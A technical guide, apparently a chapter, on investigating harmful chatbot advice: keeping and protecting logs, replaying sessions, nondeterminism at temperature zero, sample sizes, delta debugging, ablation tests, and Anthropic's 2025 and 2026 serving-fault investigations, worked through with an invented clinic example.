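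They recommend that developers and operators keep complete logs for a standard period and extend it when an investigation begins. They also suggest longer periods for uses where incidents are more likely or more severe, which seems to include advice about medicines. Keeping logs longer means the operator holds more private conversations, any of which could leak.

A patient who is frightened or embarrassed by an answer may delete the conversation before thinking of complaining, and this may also delete the trace, depending on the chatbot's design. Staff who take a report should ask the user to keep the conversation and explain what the operator will keep. European data-protection law lets people request the erasure of their data, with exceptions such as records needed in a legal claim. If the operator must erase the session, it can still write a test case with the same medicine and question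 but none of the patient's details.

In the United States and some other countries, however, a company that expects a lawsuit must stop destroying relevant records, and a court can order it to keep data it would normally delete. The order may cover conversations of people who are not involved in the dispute and believed their messages had been deleted. The operator should move these records to a separate store that only a few people can open, and delete them when the duty to keep them ends.

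### Who may read the conversations

Even when the trace exists, the people who could diagnose the fault may not have permission to read it. Anthropic had this problem in 2025, while looking for the serving faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse. Its privacy and security controls limited how and when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. The company wrote that this prevented engineers from examining the interactions they needed to find or reproduce the bugs. It did not estimate how much time the controls added, but they probably caused only part of the delay, because the company also blamed its own noisy evaluations.

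Anthropic used the controls to protect users' privacy, and the case for them is even stronger with a health chatbot. Patients may type things they have told nobody else, and in a small town the clinic's staff may know them. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Loose access could also make the advice worse, because patients who expect strangers to read their messages may leave out a pregnancy or an addiction that affects what the chatbot should advise.

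A report button eases the conflict for the reported session, since the operator can state beside the button that staff will read the conversation. Searching for other patients who received the same advice is a harder problem, because they have not complained or agreed to anything. Software can do most of that search without showing anyone the text. The pharmacist can then see the question, the passage and the answer, without the patient's name or the rest of the conversation. If the pharmacist needs more, someone outside the investigation can approve access for a few days, and the system can record who opened which session. Anthropic said it would build tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing their privacy.

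Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones on request. In cases of harmful advice, the most sensitive details are often the ones that made the advice dangerous. The clinic can replace a patient's name and address with invented ones with little effect on the investigation, but if it removes the medicine, the dose or the kidney disease, a reviewer can no longer tell whether the answer was safe. Automatic redaction may also mistake a medicine's name for a person's.

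Redaction also changes the context, which may change the failure rate. The team should keep an unredacted copy under tight control until it has finished the replays. It can then replay the redacted version and, if the failure rate is about the same, use that version in later tests.

### The bromide case: investigating without the log

The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had no trace of his chatbot session. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*) does provide firm medical evidence. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and his psychosis improved during three weeks in hospital.

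Their evidence about the chatbot is much weaker, and is mainly the man's own account, given as he recovered from the psychosis. He said that he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can take the place of chloride. The report adds that the answer was probably about other purposes, such as cleaning. The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but wrote that they would never know for certain what the answer had been.

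They also asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and mentioned that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. They do not report how many times they tried. According to Futurism's *Bro Moment*, the news site 404 Media got a similar result when it asked ChatGPT the same question. ChatGPT listed sodium bromide and asked for more context but never warned against it.

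These tests show that ChatGPT could name bromide without a warning when asked about chloride with no context. A chemist might find that answer sensible. In both accounts, the question did not mention food, so the tests do not show what ChatGPT would have told someone who planned to eat the substitute. They also did not include whatever the man had typed earlier in his conversation.

Some retellings go beyond the evidence. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, and that the doctors asked it about removing chloride from the diet. The case report does not describe their question that way. Digital Trends says the man acted on ChatGPT's advice, which the doctors could not confirm.

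At least three conversations would fit what they found. The man may have asked a general chemistry question and applied the answer to his meals, in which case the chatbot should have asked what the substitute was for. He may have said he wanted to change his diet and been offered bromide anyway, which would be a much worse fault. Or the chatbot may have warned him, and he ignored or forgot it. Reading the trace would probably have settled the matter in minutes, if anyone had kept it long enough. The man took bromide for about three months before he went to hospital, so a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted about two months before the doctors first saw him.

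## Reproducing the answer in staging

Once the team has the trace, it tries to make the chatbot give the harmful answer again in staging, where no patient will see it. The stored answer already proves that the chatbot gave the advice. Reproducing the answer shows the team how often the fault occurs and provides a baseline for testing changes to each part of the system.

### Replays and fresh runs

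In a replay, the software doesn't search the leaflets or load memory notes again, because the recorded context already contains the results. In the invented example, every replay contains the passage about medicine B, even if the clinic's search would now return the right leaflet. Replays show how the model responds to that context, but not whether the system would still assemble it today.

For that, the team needs a fresh run, which sends the patient's message through all of staging as if it had just arrived. The software searches the leaflets, loads the memory, runs both filters and calls the model. A fresh run of turn 14 should start from the 13 earlier turns as recorded in the trace. If a tester typed in the patient's messages one by one, the chatbot would write new replies, and the conversation might be different by turn 14. hamel.dev's *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?*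 (2025) calls this N-1 testing, because the team supplies all but the last turn of a real conversation and sees what happens next. According to the guide, this often works better than having another model play the user, though it is less flexible.

The tester should also paste the patient's last message, typing errors included, instead of paraphrasing it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

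The two tests are most useful together. If the team has run each one enough times to trust an absence of harmful answers, it can interpret the results roughly as follows.

| Replays | Fresh runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Harmful answers | The fault is still present, and other users may meet it |
| Harmful answers | None | The recorded context leads to the fault, but the system no longer assembles that context, or seldom does |
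| None | Harmful answers | The trace is incomplete, or something has changed since the session and now causes the fault |
| None | None | The fault is rare, or it depended on a model version, setting or server that staging lacks |

### What may differ from the original session

If the team copies the live system into staging after the complaint, the copy may include the containment measure. Every new run would then return the clinic's fixed message about missed doses. The team should instead build staging from the versions it saved before containment.

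The document collection is another common difference. If someone has corrected or re-indexed the leaflets since the session, the same search may return different passages. Memory also differs, because a tester's account has no notes about the patient, or has notes about the tester. The patient's own notes may have changed since the complaint, so the team needs them as they stood when the chatbot answered.

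Many chatbots also put the current date in the context. If a patient wrote on a Monday about missing Saturday's tablet, the gap would appear longer in a rerun on Thursday, and the right advice might be different. The team can avoid this by setting the staging clock to the time of the original session. Live tools may also return different results later, so the team should feed in the recorded ones.

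Experiment flags are easy to miss because they don't appear on the screen. The patient may have had different trial features from the tester, and staff accounts often have some that patients lack. A tester who calls the model directly, bypassing the clinic's software, will also miss any fault in that software.

The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. If the recorded version is gone, the team can no longer measure its failure rate. Testing the replacement is still worthwhile because it can show whether current patients are at risk, but a clean result is only weak evidence about the old model.

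Even if the team restores all of these, the model's answers will vary because of sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 should in principle remove this variation, since the software then always picks the token with the highest score.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

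The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses how to group the additions partly by the batch's size. The number of other people using the chatbot can therefore slightly change a token's score. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

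Thinking Machines Lab showed that a common explanation for varying answers, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. They then replaced the model's routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

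Later studies measured how often this changes more than the wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) changed the shape of the batch for 188 requests that required a tool call, and the model made a different call in two of them. In a chatbot that looks up patients' records, a different call could fetch different information.

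The same prompt can still produce different texts on a staging server with no other users. Qi and colleagues also ran one prompt alone on an Nvidia H100 processor with the default settings and got more than one text. Once, at the 280th step, a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and two tokens swapped ranks. The variation stopped when they disabled one routine.

Different hardware adds more variation. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a competition mathematics test, the accuracy of one model that writes out long reasoning before it answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. For the two models without long reasoning, the standard deviation on the same test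 was under 2 points. Clinics that test on cheaper processors than they use for patients should still expect some difference. Batch-invariant routines don't remove it because their results still depend on the type of processor, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains.

Recording the seed helps only in part, because a seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic behind the probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, likewise writes that the limit on how closely a replay can match the original depends on batch invariance in the serving software, not on control of the seed. To regenerate an answer word for word, an operator needs the seed, batch-invariant software and the original set-up. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026)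 reports identical results when the researchers kept the same processor model, software versions, number format and division of the model among processors.

This is becoming easier for operators that run their own models. The *Batch Invariance* page in the manual for vLLM, a widely used serving program, describes a beta mode that gives repeatable answers with a fixed seed, even at temperature 0.7. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, says its developers built batch-invariant routines throughout, partly to help with debugging. The main objection has been that repeatable modes are slow. Xin and colleagues found that existing ones took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Customers of a commercial provider usually can't choose such a mode.

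In most investigations, the team needs to know how likely the harmful advice is rather than reproduce it word for word, so it should replay the context many times at the temperature recorded in the trace. Replaying it at temperature 0 to remove the randomness can hide the fault. If the harmful wording is always less likely than a safe one, the model will almost never produce it at temperature 0, though it may do so for one patient in ten at 0.7.

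Angell and colleagues measured this effect with 313 requests for harmful material. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they drew one answer to each at temperature 0. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. The users of a popular chatbot may together ask the same thing 10,000 times.

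### How many replays the team needs

If each replay gives the harmful answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n replays all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

In the invented example, the clinic replays the recorded context 200 times at the original temperature of 0.7. A pharmacist reads the answers and finds that 18 recommend two doses of medicine A together, so the estimated failure rate is 9%.

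Another 200 replays would probably give a slightly different number, so the team should report a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice when failures are few. For an observed share f in n replays, its limits are

( f + z²/2n ± z √( f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 failures in 200 replays, this gives about 5.8% to 13.8%. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, roughly 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. A simpler textbook formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when there are no failures: after 20 clean replays, it would give a range from 0% to 0%.

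At a failure rate of 9%, ten replays would all miss the fault 39% of the time (0.91 to the power of 10), so a tester who saw ten safe answers would have learned very little. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the clinic needs 32 replays. It would need 51 if the failure rate were at the lower end of the interval, 21 if it were at the upper end, and far more for rarer faults.

| Failure rate | Chance that ten replays all miss it | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it |
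|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 9% | 39% | 32 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

When no replay fails, the team can still calculate how common the fault might be. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the failure rate at which n replays would all be clean only 5% of the time. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. After 200 clean replays, the true rate could therefore still be about 1.5%. At that rate, if 1,000 patients a year sent that context, about 15 of them would get the harmful answer.

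Developers can estimate very low rates with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, generated answers from the altered version, and used the two versions' probabilities to correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic that buys its model doesn't have.

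The formulas assume that the replays are independent. If the software returns a stored answer, or if every replay uses the same seed, 200 replays may amount to one answer counted 200 times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) checked for this before counting failures, and confirmed that each prompt had produced 100 separate answers at each temperature.

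Errors in judging the answers also affect the rate. Two graders (the people, rules or models that decide whether an answer passes) may classify the same text differently. Larsen had two language models judge the answers from two of his models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers. For one of the models being judged, the share of requests with inconsistent outcomes was 32% using one judge's labels and 27.3% using the other's. If a language model sorts the clinic's 200 replays, the pharmacist should read every answer it marks as harmful and a sample of the rest.

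Larsen also calculated that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 matched the result of repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. But agreement with the usual answer is little use to an investigator examining a complaint about an unusual one. In the clinic's case, a single replay would give the usual, safe answer 91% of the time.

### Shortening the conversation

A long conversation is slow to read and expensive to replay 200 times, and most of it may have nothing to do with the fault, so the team can look for a shorter version that still produces the harmful answer. hamel.dev gives the example of a shopping chatbot that states the wrong return policy in the fourth turn of a conversation. The investigator asks about the return period for that product in a new conversation. If the answer is still wrong, the earlier turns weren't needed to reproduce the error, and the fault probably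 lies in retrieval or in the model's knowledge.

If the single question gets only safe answers, the team has to find out which earlier turns are needed to reproduce the harmful one. Delta debugging is a systematic way to do this. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) traces it to the Mozilla browser, whose developers received crash reports with long web pages attached and wanted to know which part caused the crash. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies the method to the examples in a prompt and credits the standard algorithm, ddmin, to Zeller and Hildebrandt.

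The algorithm divides the input into parts, tests each part alone, and then tests the input with each part removed. Whenever a smaller version still fails, the algorithm continues with that version. When none does, it divides the input more finely. Suppose an eight-turn conversation leads to a harmful answer to the next question only if turns 3 and 6 are both present. The team tests turns 1 to 4 alone and turns 5 to 8 alone, and both give safe answers. It then divides the conversation into four pairs of turns, and no pair alone produces the harmful answer. But the answer is still harmful when the team removes turns 1 and 2, and when it then removes turns 7 and 8 too. The team then tries removing single turns and can discard turns 4 and 5, which leaves 3 and 6.

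Engineers call such a result 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the fault disappear. It may not be the shortest version that fails, because removing two turns at once might still leave the fault in place. It makes sense to remove the message and reply in each turn together, so that the model doesn't receive an answer without its question. The team can then shorten the remaining turns sentence by sentence.

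*DDOR* (2026) uses delta debugging on chatbots for the opposite fault, unnecessary refusals. In its example, the method isolates a phrase about creating "misleading and convincing hoaxes" that can make a model refuse a legitimate request. The same procedure works for harmful advice, with two complications.

Delta debugging normally relies on the same input always giving the same result, but the clinic's fault appears in only 9% of replays. If the team replays each version 32 times, it has about a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a version that still fails at that rate. Over 20 such versions, the chance of at least one mistake is about 64%. Doubling to 64 replays per version lowers that overall chance to about 5%. A cut may also reduce the failure rate without removing the fault, so the team should replay the final short version 200 times and compare its failure rate with the original's.

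The other complication is that the short version may fail for a different reason from the original. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses delta debugging to repair translated computer code, includes a warning that a test with only two results, pass and fail, does not distinguish between causes of failure. In the clinic's case, a careless cut could remove the name of medicine A from the patient's question. The model might then recommend a double dose in every replay, because the only medicine named in its context would be medicine B. A test that looked for the words "two doses" would count this as the same fault, although the advice is correct for medicine B. The team should test for the exact error, a double dose of medicine A, and a pharmacist should read the short version before anyone relies on it.

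Shortening the trace also removes much of what the patient said about other matters, which makes the case easier to share with colleagues or the provider. The team should keep the full trace in case the short version is misleading.

### Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025

Testers can fail to find a fault that users meet every day. This happened in two investigations by Anthropic, both into poor answers rather than harmful advice. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three faults in the systems that run its models.

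The routing error began on 5 August and sent a small share of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests increased the share, which peaked two days later. After one request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change, which looked standard.

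Sticky routing breaks the assumption that every replay has the same chance of failing. If a tester's requests all went to a server that was working correctly, even thousands of replays would not reveal the fault, and the 3/n rule would give a limit that is too low.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU processors. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Such answers are easy to recognise, and the company reversed the change on 2 September.

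The compiler bug was much harder to reproduce. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and had added a workaround. The token was dropped because operations that should have agreed on it were rounding to different levels of precision. In late August 2025, engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

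This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so an engineer could change the fault by trying to examine it. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

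Engineers found the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. They later noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there on 12 September. They couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but reversed the change anyway as a precaution. Anthropic also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

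Anthropic's usual evaluations hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that checks only the final result would miss such a mistake. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems, where faults like the routing error occur.

### The fault in resumed Claude Code sessions in 2026

The 2026 fault, which made Claude Code forgetful, was in the software around the model. Anthropic introduced it on 26 March in a change meant to make sessions idle for more than an hour faster and cheaper to resume. After an hour, the company's servers no longer held the processed text of the conversation and had to process it again, which took less work when there was less text.

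Because of the bug, the software kept only the latest block of reasoning at every turn after the pause. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users also complained of odd tool choices, and some reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused the faster usage too, because each deletion forced the servers to process the conversation again.

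The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. The fault was missed partly because it appeared only in sessions resumed after an hour idle, so a short test in a new session would not reveal it.

Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the versions customers used. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April.

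Other changes made the complaints harder to interpret. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning on 4 March, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. It added the instruction to keep answers short on 16 April. An engineer who tried to reproduce "Claude has got worse" in late March was therefore looking at two faults at once, and complaints from early March couldn't have been about the deleted reasoning. None of these changes affected people who called the model directly through Anthropic's API, so testing through the API would not have reproduced the faults.

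Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to identify the faults. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. During the investigation, the company ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Given enough surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7, but not when using Opus 4.6.

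The two investigations call for different kinds of test. In the resumed sessions, reasoning was missing from the context. An engineer with a complete trace could have seen this and replayed the damaged context at once, whereas a fresh run needed an hour's pause and the right experiment flags. The 2025 faults were in the servers, so replaying the intact context on a healthy server would have given good answers. The engineers needed to know which server had handled the original request and to test that one.

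### When the answer does not come back

If neither replays nor fresh runs produce the harmful answer, the report may still be true. The team may have run too few tests, or staging may lack the model version, experiment flag or server that mattered. If the trace contains the answer, the clinic knows that the patient received it, even if staging never reproduces it. A team with only a screenshot can't rebuild the context, so its own safe answers are even weaker evidence against the report.

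Before giving up on reproducing the answer, the team should compare the configuration in the trace with the staging configuration line by line, and repeat the test on the live servers from a test account whose answers no patient can see. If the model comes from an outside provider, the team should send that provider the original request's ID. It should also look for similar complaints, because several unconnected users who describe the same error are unlikely to have invented it.

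The team should then record what it tested and how often. "We saw no harmful answer in 200 replays, so the rate for this context in staging is probably below 1.5%" is more useful to a later investigator than "could not reproduce". Staff can tell the patient that they haven't yet been able to make the chatbot repeat the advice and are keeping the case open.

The clinic doesn't have to reproduce the answer before making repairs. It can see from the trace that its search returned a leaflet for the wrong medicine, and it should fix that even if all 200 replays give safe advice. If an answer could kill someone, the clinic can also reverse a recent change on suspicion alone, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. But the clinic will find it hard to show that a repair worked if it didn't measure the failure rate beforehand.

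## Finding the part at fault, and faults in the instructions

In the invented example, the clinic's replays of the recorded context produce advice to take a double dose of medicine A about 9% of the time. To find out why, the team changes one part of that context, replays it the same number of times, and compares the two failure rates. This is called an ablation. If the rate drops by more than chance would explain, the changed part was a contributing cause.

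### Why reading the trace is not enough

The trace led the clinic to suspect the passage about medicine B and the line about pharmacists. Both may be at fault, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it.

They met this problem when they studied how malicious text reaches AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). In 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks, the text arrived in a response from an online service. That share mostly reflects the makeup of the collection, since 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled delivered the text that way, so it is weak evidence that such responses are the most dangerous route. The clinic's line about pharmacists raises the same difficulty because it is in the context of every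 session and so accompanies safe answers as well as harmful ones.

### Changing one part and nothing else

The team changes only the suspected part and keeps the model version, the temperature and the rest of the context the same. It can replace the wrong passage with the right one, delete a line from the system prompt, or supply the result that a failed lookup should have returned. If a correct version exists, substituting it is usually more informative than deleting the bad part. Deleting the leaflet, for example, would make the model answer from what it learned in training, and the clinic does not plan to run its chatbot that way.

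For the clinic, the 200 unedited replays serve as the control. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) explain that an agent that fails a task may succeed on a second try without any help. They therefore compare each corrected run with a "placebo" run, which goes through the same restore-and-continue procedure with the agent's original action, and count only the difference in results as the correction's effect.

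An edit can also change the failure rate for reasons unrelated to the content of the edited part. Deleting a line shortens the prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocuous rewording can have a large effect. To check, the team can replace the line about pharmacists with a harmless one of the same length, such as an instruction on how to write dates. If the rate drops as far as it did after the deletion, the shorter prompt was not the reason. The team can also reword an unrelated line, which should leave the rate near 9%.

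Replaying turn 14 without the line measures only its direct effect on the last answer. The context still contains the replies the chatbot wrote in turns 1 to 13 with the line in place. If those replies are brisk and never mention a pharmacist, the model may continue that way. To include this indirect effect, the team has to rerun the conversation from the start without the line, sending the patient's recorded messages in order and letting the model write each reply again. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a narrower version called Turn Surgery, which changes one of the model's earlier replies and then sends the user's later messages as recorded. With both methods, a real patient might have written something else after a different reply.

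If the chatbot uses tools, the team should compare its restored copy with the original system, because restored copies can agree with one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a program whose tools fail at random, saving it in 24 states and restoring each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. The differences disappeared once the researchers saved that position too.

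### Tests for common suspects

| Suspected cause | Test and result that would confirm it | Result that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated passage | Put in the right passage, and the failure rate drops | The rate stays the same |
| Line in the system prompt | Delete or rewrite the line, and the rate drops | The rate stays the same, even when other suspect lines go too |
| Lost conversation history | Restore the missing turns, and the rate drops | The recorded context has every turn |
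| Earlier answer by the chatbot | Correct that answer, and the rate drops | The rate stays the same |
| False memory note | Correct the note, and the rate drops | The context has no notes, or the rate stays the same |
| Failed or false tool result | Supply the correct result, and the rate drops | The rate stays the same |
| New model version | Replay on the previous version, and the rate is lower | Both versions fail equally often |
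| Filter that cut a warning | Compare the model's answer with the one the user received, and only the model's has the warning | The two texts are identical |
| Faulty server | Replay on the original server and on others, and only the original fails | All the servers, including the original, fail equally often |
| Old scripted reply | Send the message through the whole system, and the same text returns each time without a model call | The trace has a model call that produced the text |

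"The same" here means that any difference is too small to detect with that number of replays. With a 9% failure rate, 20 replays of each version are too few to rule anything out. If the rate stays high after the team has corrected everything in the context, the fault is probably in the model or the servers.

Testing many possible causes also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a team that deletes ten harmless lines one at a time has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one "significant" change. The team should repeat any surprising result with new replays before acting on it.

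### The invented example in four versions

Testing parts only one at a time can mislead the team. If two lines in a prompt both discourage referrals, deleting either one leaves the other in place, and the failure rate may barely change. The team might then wrongly conclude that neither line is at fault. A factorial test avoids this by replaying the conversation with every combination of the suspected parts.

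The clinic suspects two parts, so it needs four versions: one unedited, two with a single part edited, and one with both edited. It has already measured the unedited version as the baseline, and it replays each of the other three 200 times.

| Passage | Line about pharmacists | Harmful answers in 200 replays | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine B (wrong) | Present | 18 | 9% |
| Medicine B (wrong) | Deleted | 8 | 4% |
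| Medicine A (right) | Present | 1 | 0.5% |
| Medicine A (right) | Deleted | 0 | 0% |

To judge whether two rates differ by more than chance, the team can calculate

z = (f₁ − f₂) / √( f(1 − f)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where f₁ and f₂ are the two observed rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of replays, and f the rate in both sets combined. Correcting the passage, with the line still present, cuts the failures from 18 to 1. Here z is about 4.0, and if the passage made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The passage is a contributing cause.

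The evidence about the line is weaker. With the wrong passage in place, deleting the line cuts the failures from 18 to 8, which gives a z of about 2.03 and a p-value of about 0.04. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the line had no effect. It is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts, gives about 0.07. The 95% interval for the drop in the failure rate runs from 0.2 to 9.8 percentage points, so the line could account for half the failures or almost none.

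The clinic needs more replays to settle this. If the true rates are 9% and 4%, a test with 200 replays of each version will reach the threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 380 of each. The team should choose the number in advance, because if it keeps adding replays and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will report effects that don't exist. It should also alternate between the two versions, in case the provider changes something halfway through, and hide from the pharmacist which version produced each answer.

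The line seems to do more damage alongside the wrong passage than alongside the right one. An interaction is the difference between those two effects:

(9 − 4) − (0.5 − 0) = 4.5 percentage points

The interval around that figure includes zero, so the results from the four versions suggest an interaction but don't establish one. An interaction would make sense, because when the passage is right, the patient loses little if the chatbot doesn't mention a pharmacist.

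Because the passage and the line interact, the passage's share of the fault has no single value. Correcting the passage lowers the rate by 8.5 points if the line is present and by 4 if the team has already deleted it. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages the effect of each fix over the possible orders of making them. It assigns (8.5 + 4) / 2 = 6.25 points to the passage and (5 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.75 to the line, which add up to 9. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses an estimate of this kind to divide responsibility among the steps of an agent's run, though it tests the method only on artificial examples with known causes. The clinic can use such a split to decide what to repair first, but the split is as uncertain as the four rates used to calculate it.

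The single failure that occurred with the right passage is also worth examining, because the model may occasionally contradict the leaflet it is given, or the pharmacist may have misread the answer. A run of 200 replays without a failure does not prove that the fully corrected version is safe.

A factorial test doubles in size with each suspect part added. Five parts have 32 combinations, which would take 6,400 replays at 200 per combination. A team with that many parts can instead test each one alone, then all of them together, and add only the pairs it has reason to think interact.

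### What change logs add

A change log records what changed in the system and when. It is mainly useful for narrowing down the possible causes of an error. The clinic can find the earliest session with the same error, look up what changed shortly before it, and test those changes first.

If the log contains many versions of the system prompt, the team can find the change that caused the fault by repeatedly halving the range of versions. Suppose the chatbot rarely gives the harmful answer with the oldest of 16 versions and often gives it with the newest. The team replays the patient's context with a version from the middle, keeps the half in which the rate must have risen, and repeats. This finds the change in at most four rounds, whereas trying every version in between would take 14. It works if a single change raised the rate and no later one lowered it. Each round needs enough replays to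 tell the two rates apart.

A change made just before the first complaint is only a possible cause, since systems change all the time. The log also won't show a change that a vendor did not disclose, which the National Eating Disorders Association says happened with Tessa. Some faults have been there from the beginning. The clinic's line about pharmacists could be years older than the first wrong passage.

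### How well automated methods find the faulty step

A person can read the clinic patient's 14-turn conversation in minutes. An agent that searches, calls tools and consults other models may take dozens of steps, so its operator may want a language model to find the step that went wrong. The best-known test of this is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed tasks. Several agents worked together on each task, and people marked the step that caused the failure.

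Recent models still do poorly at finding the step at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They identified the right step in 43 to 52% of short traces (9 steps on average) and 25 to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short and 28 long traces, so a single long trace changes a score by over 3 points. On 126 of the shorter traces, the best method in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. The best specialised method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the right step 50% of the time and the right agent, which is easier, 72% of the time.

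Incomplete records make the task harder. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 failures with full traces. The paper's usual method found the right step in 30% of them, but in only 19% without the agents' inputs. Letting the method also rerun the system from a suspected step raised the 30% to 33%, a small gain for the effort.

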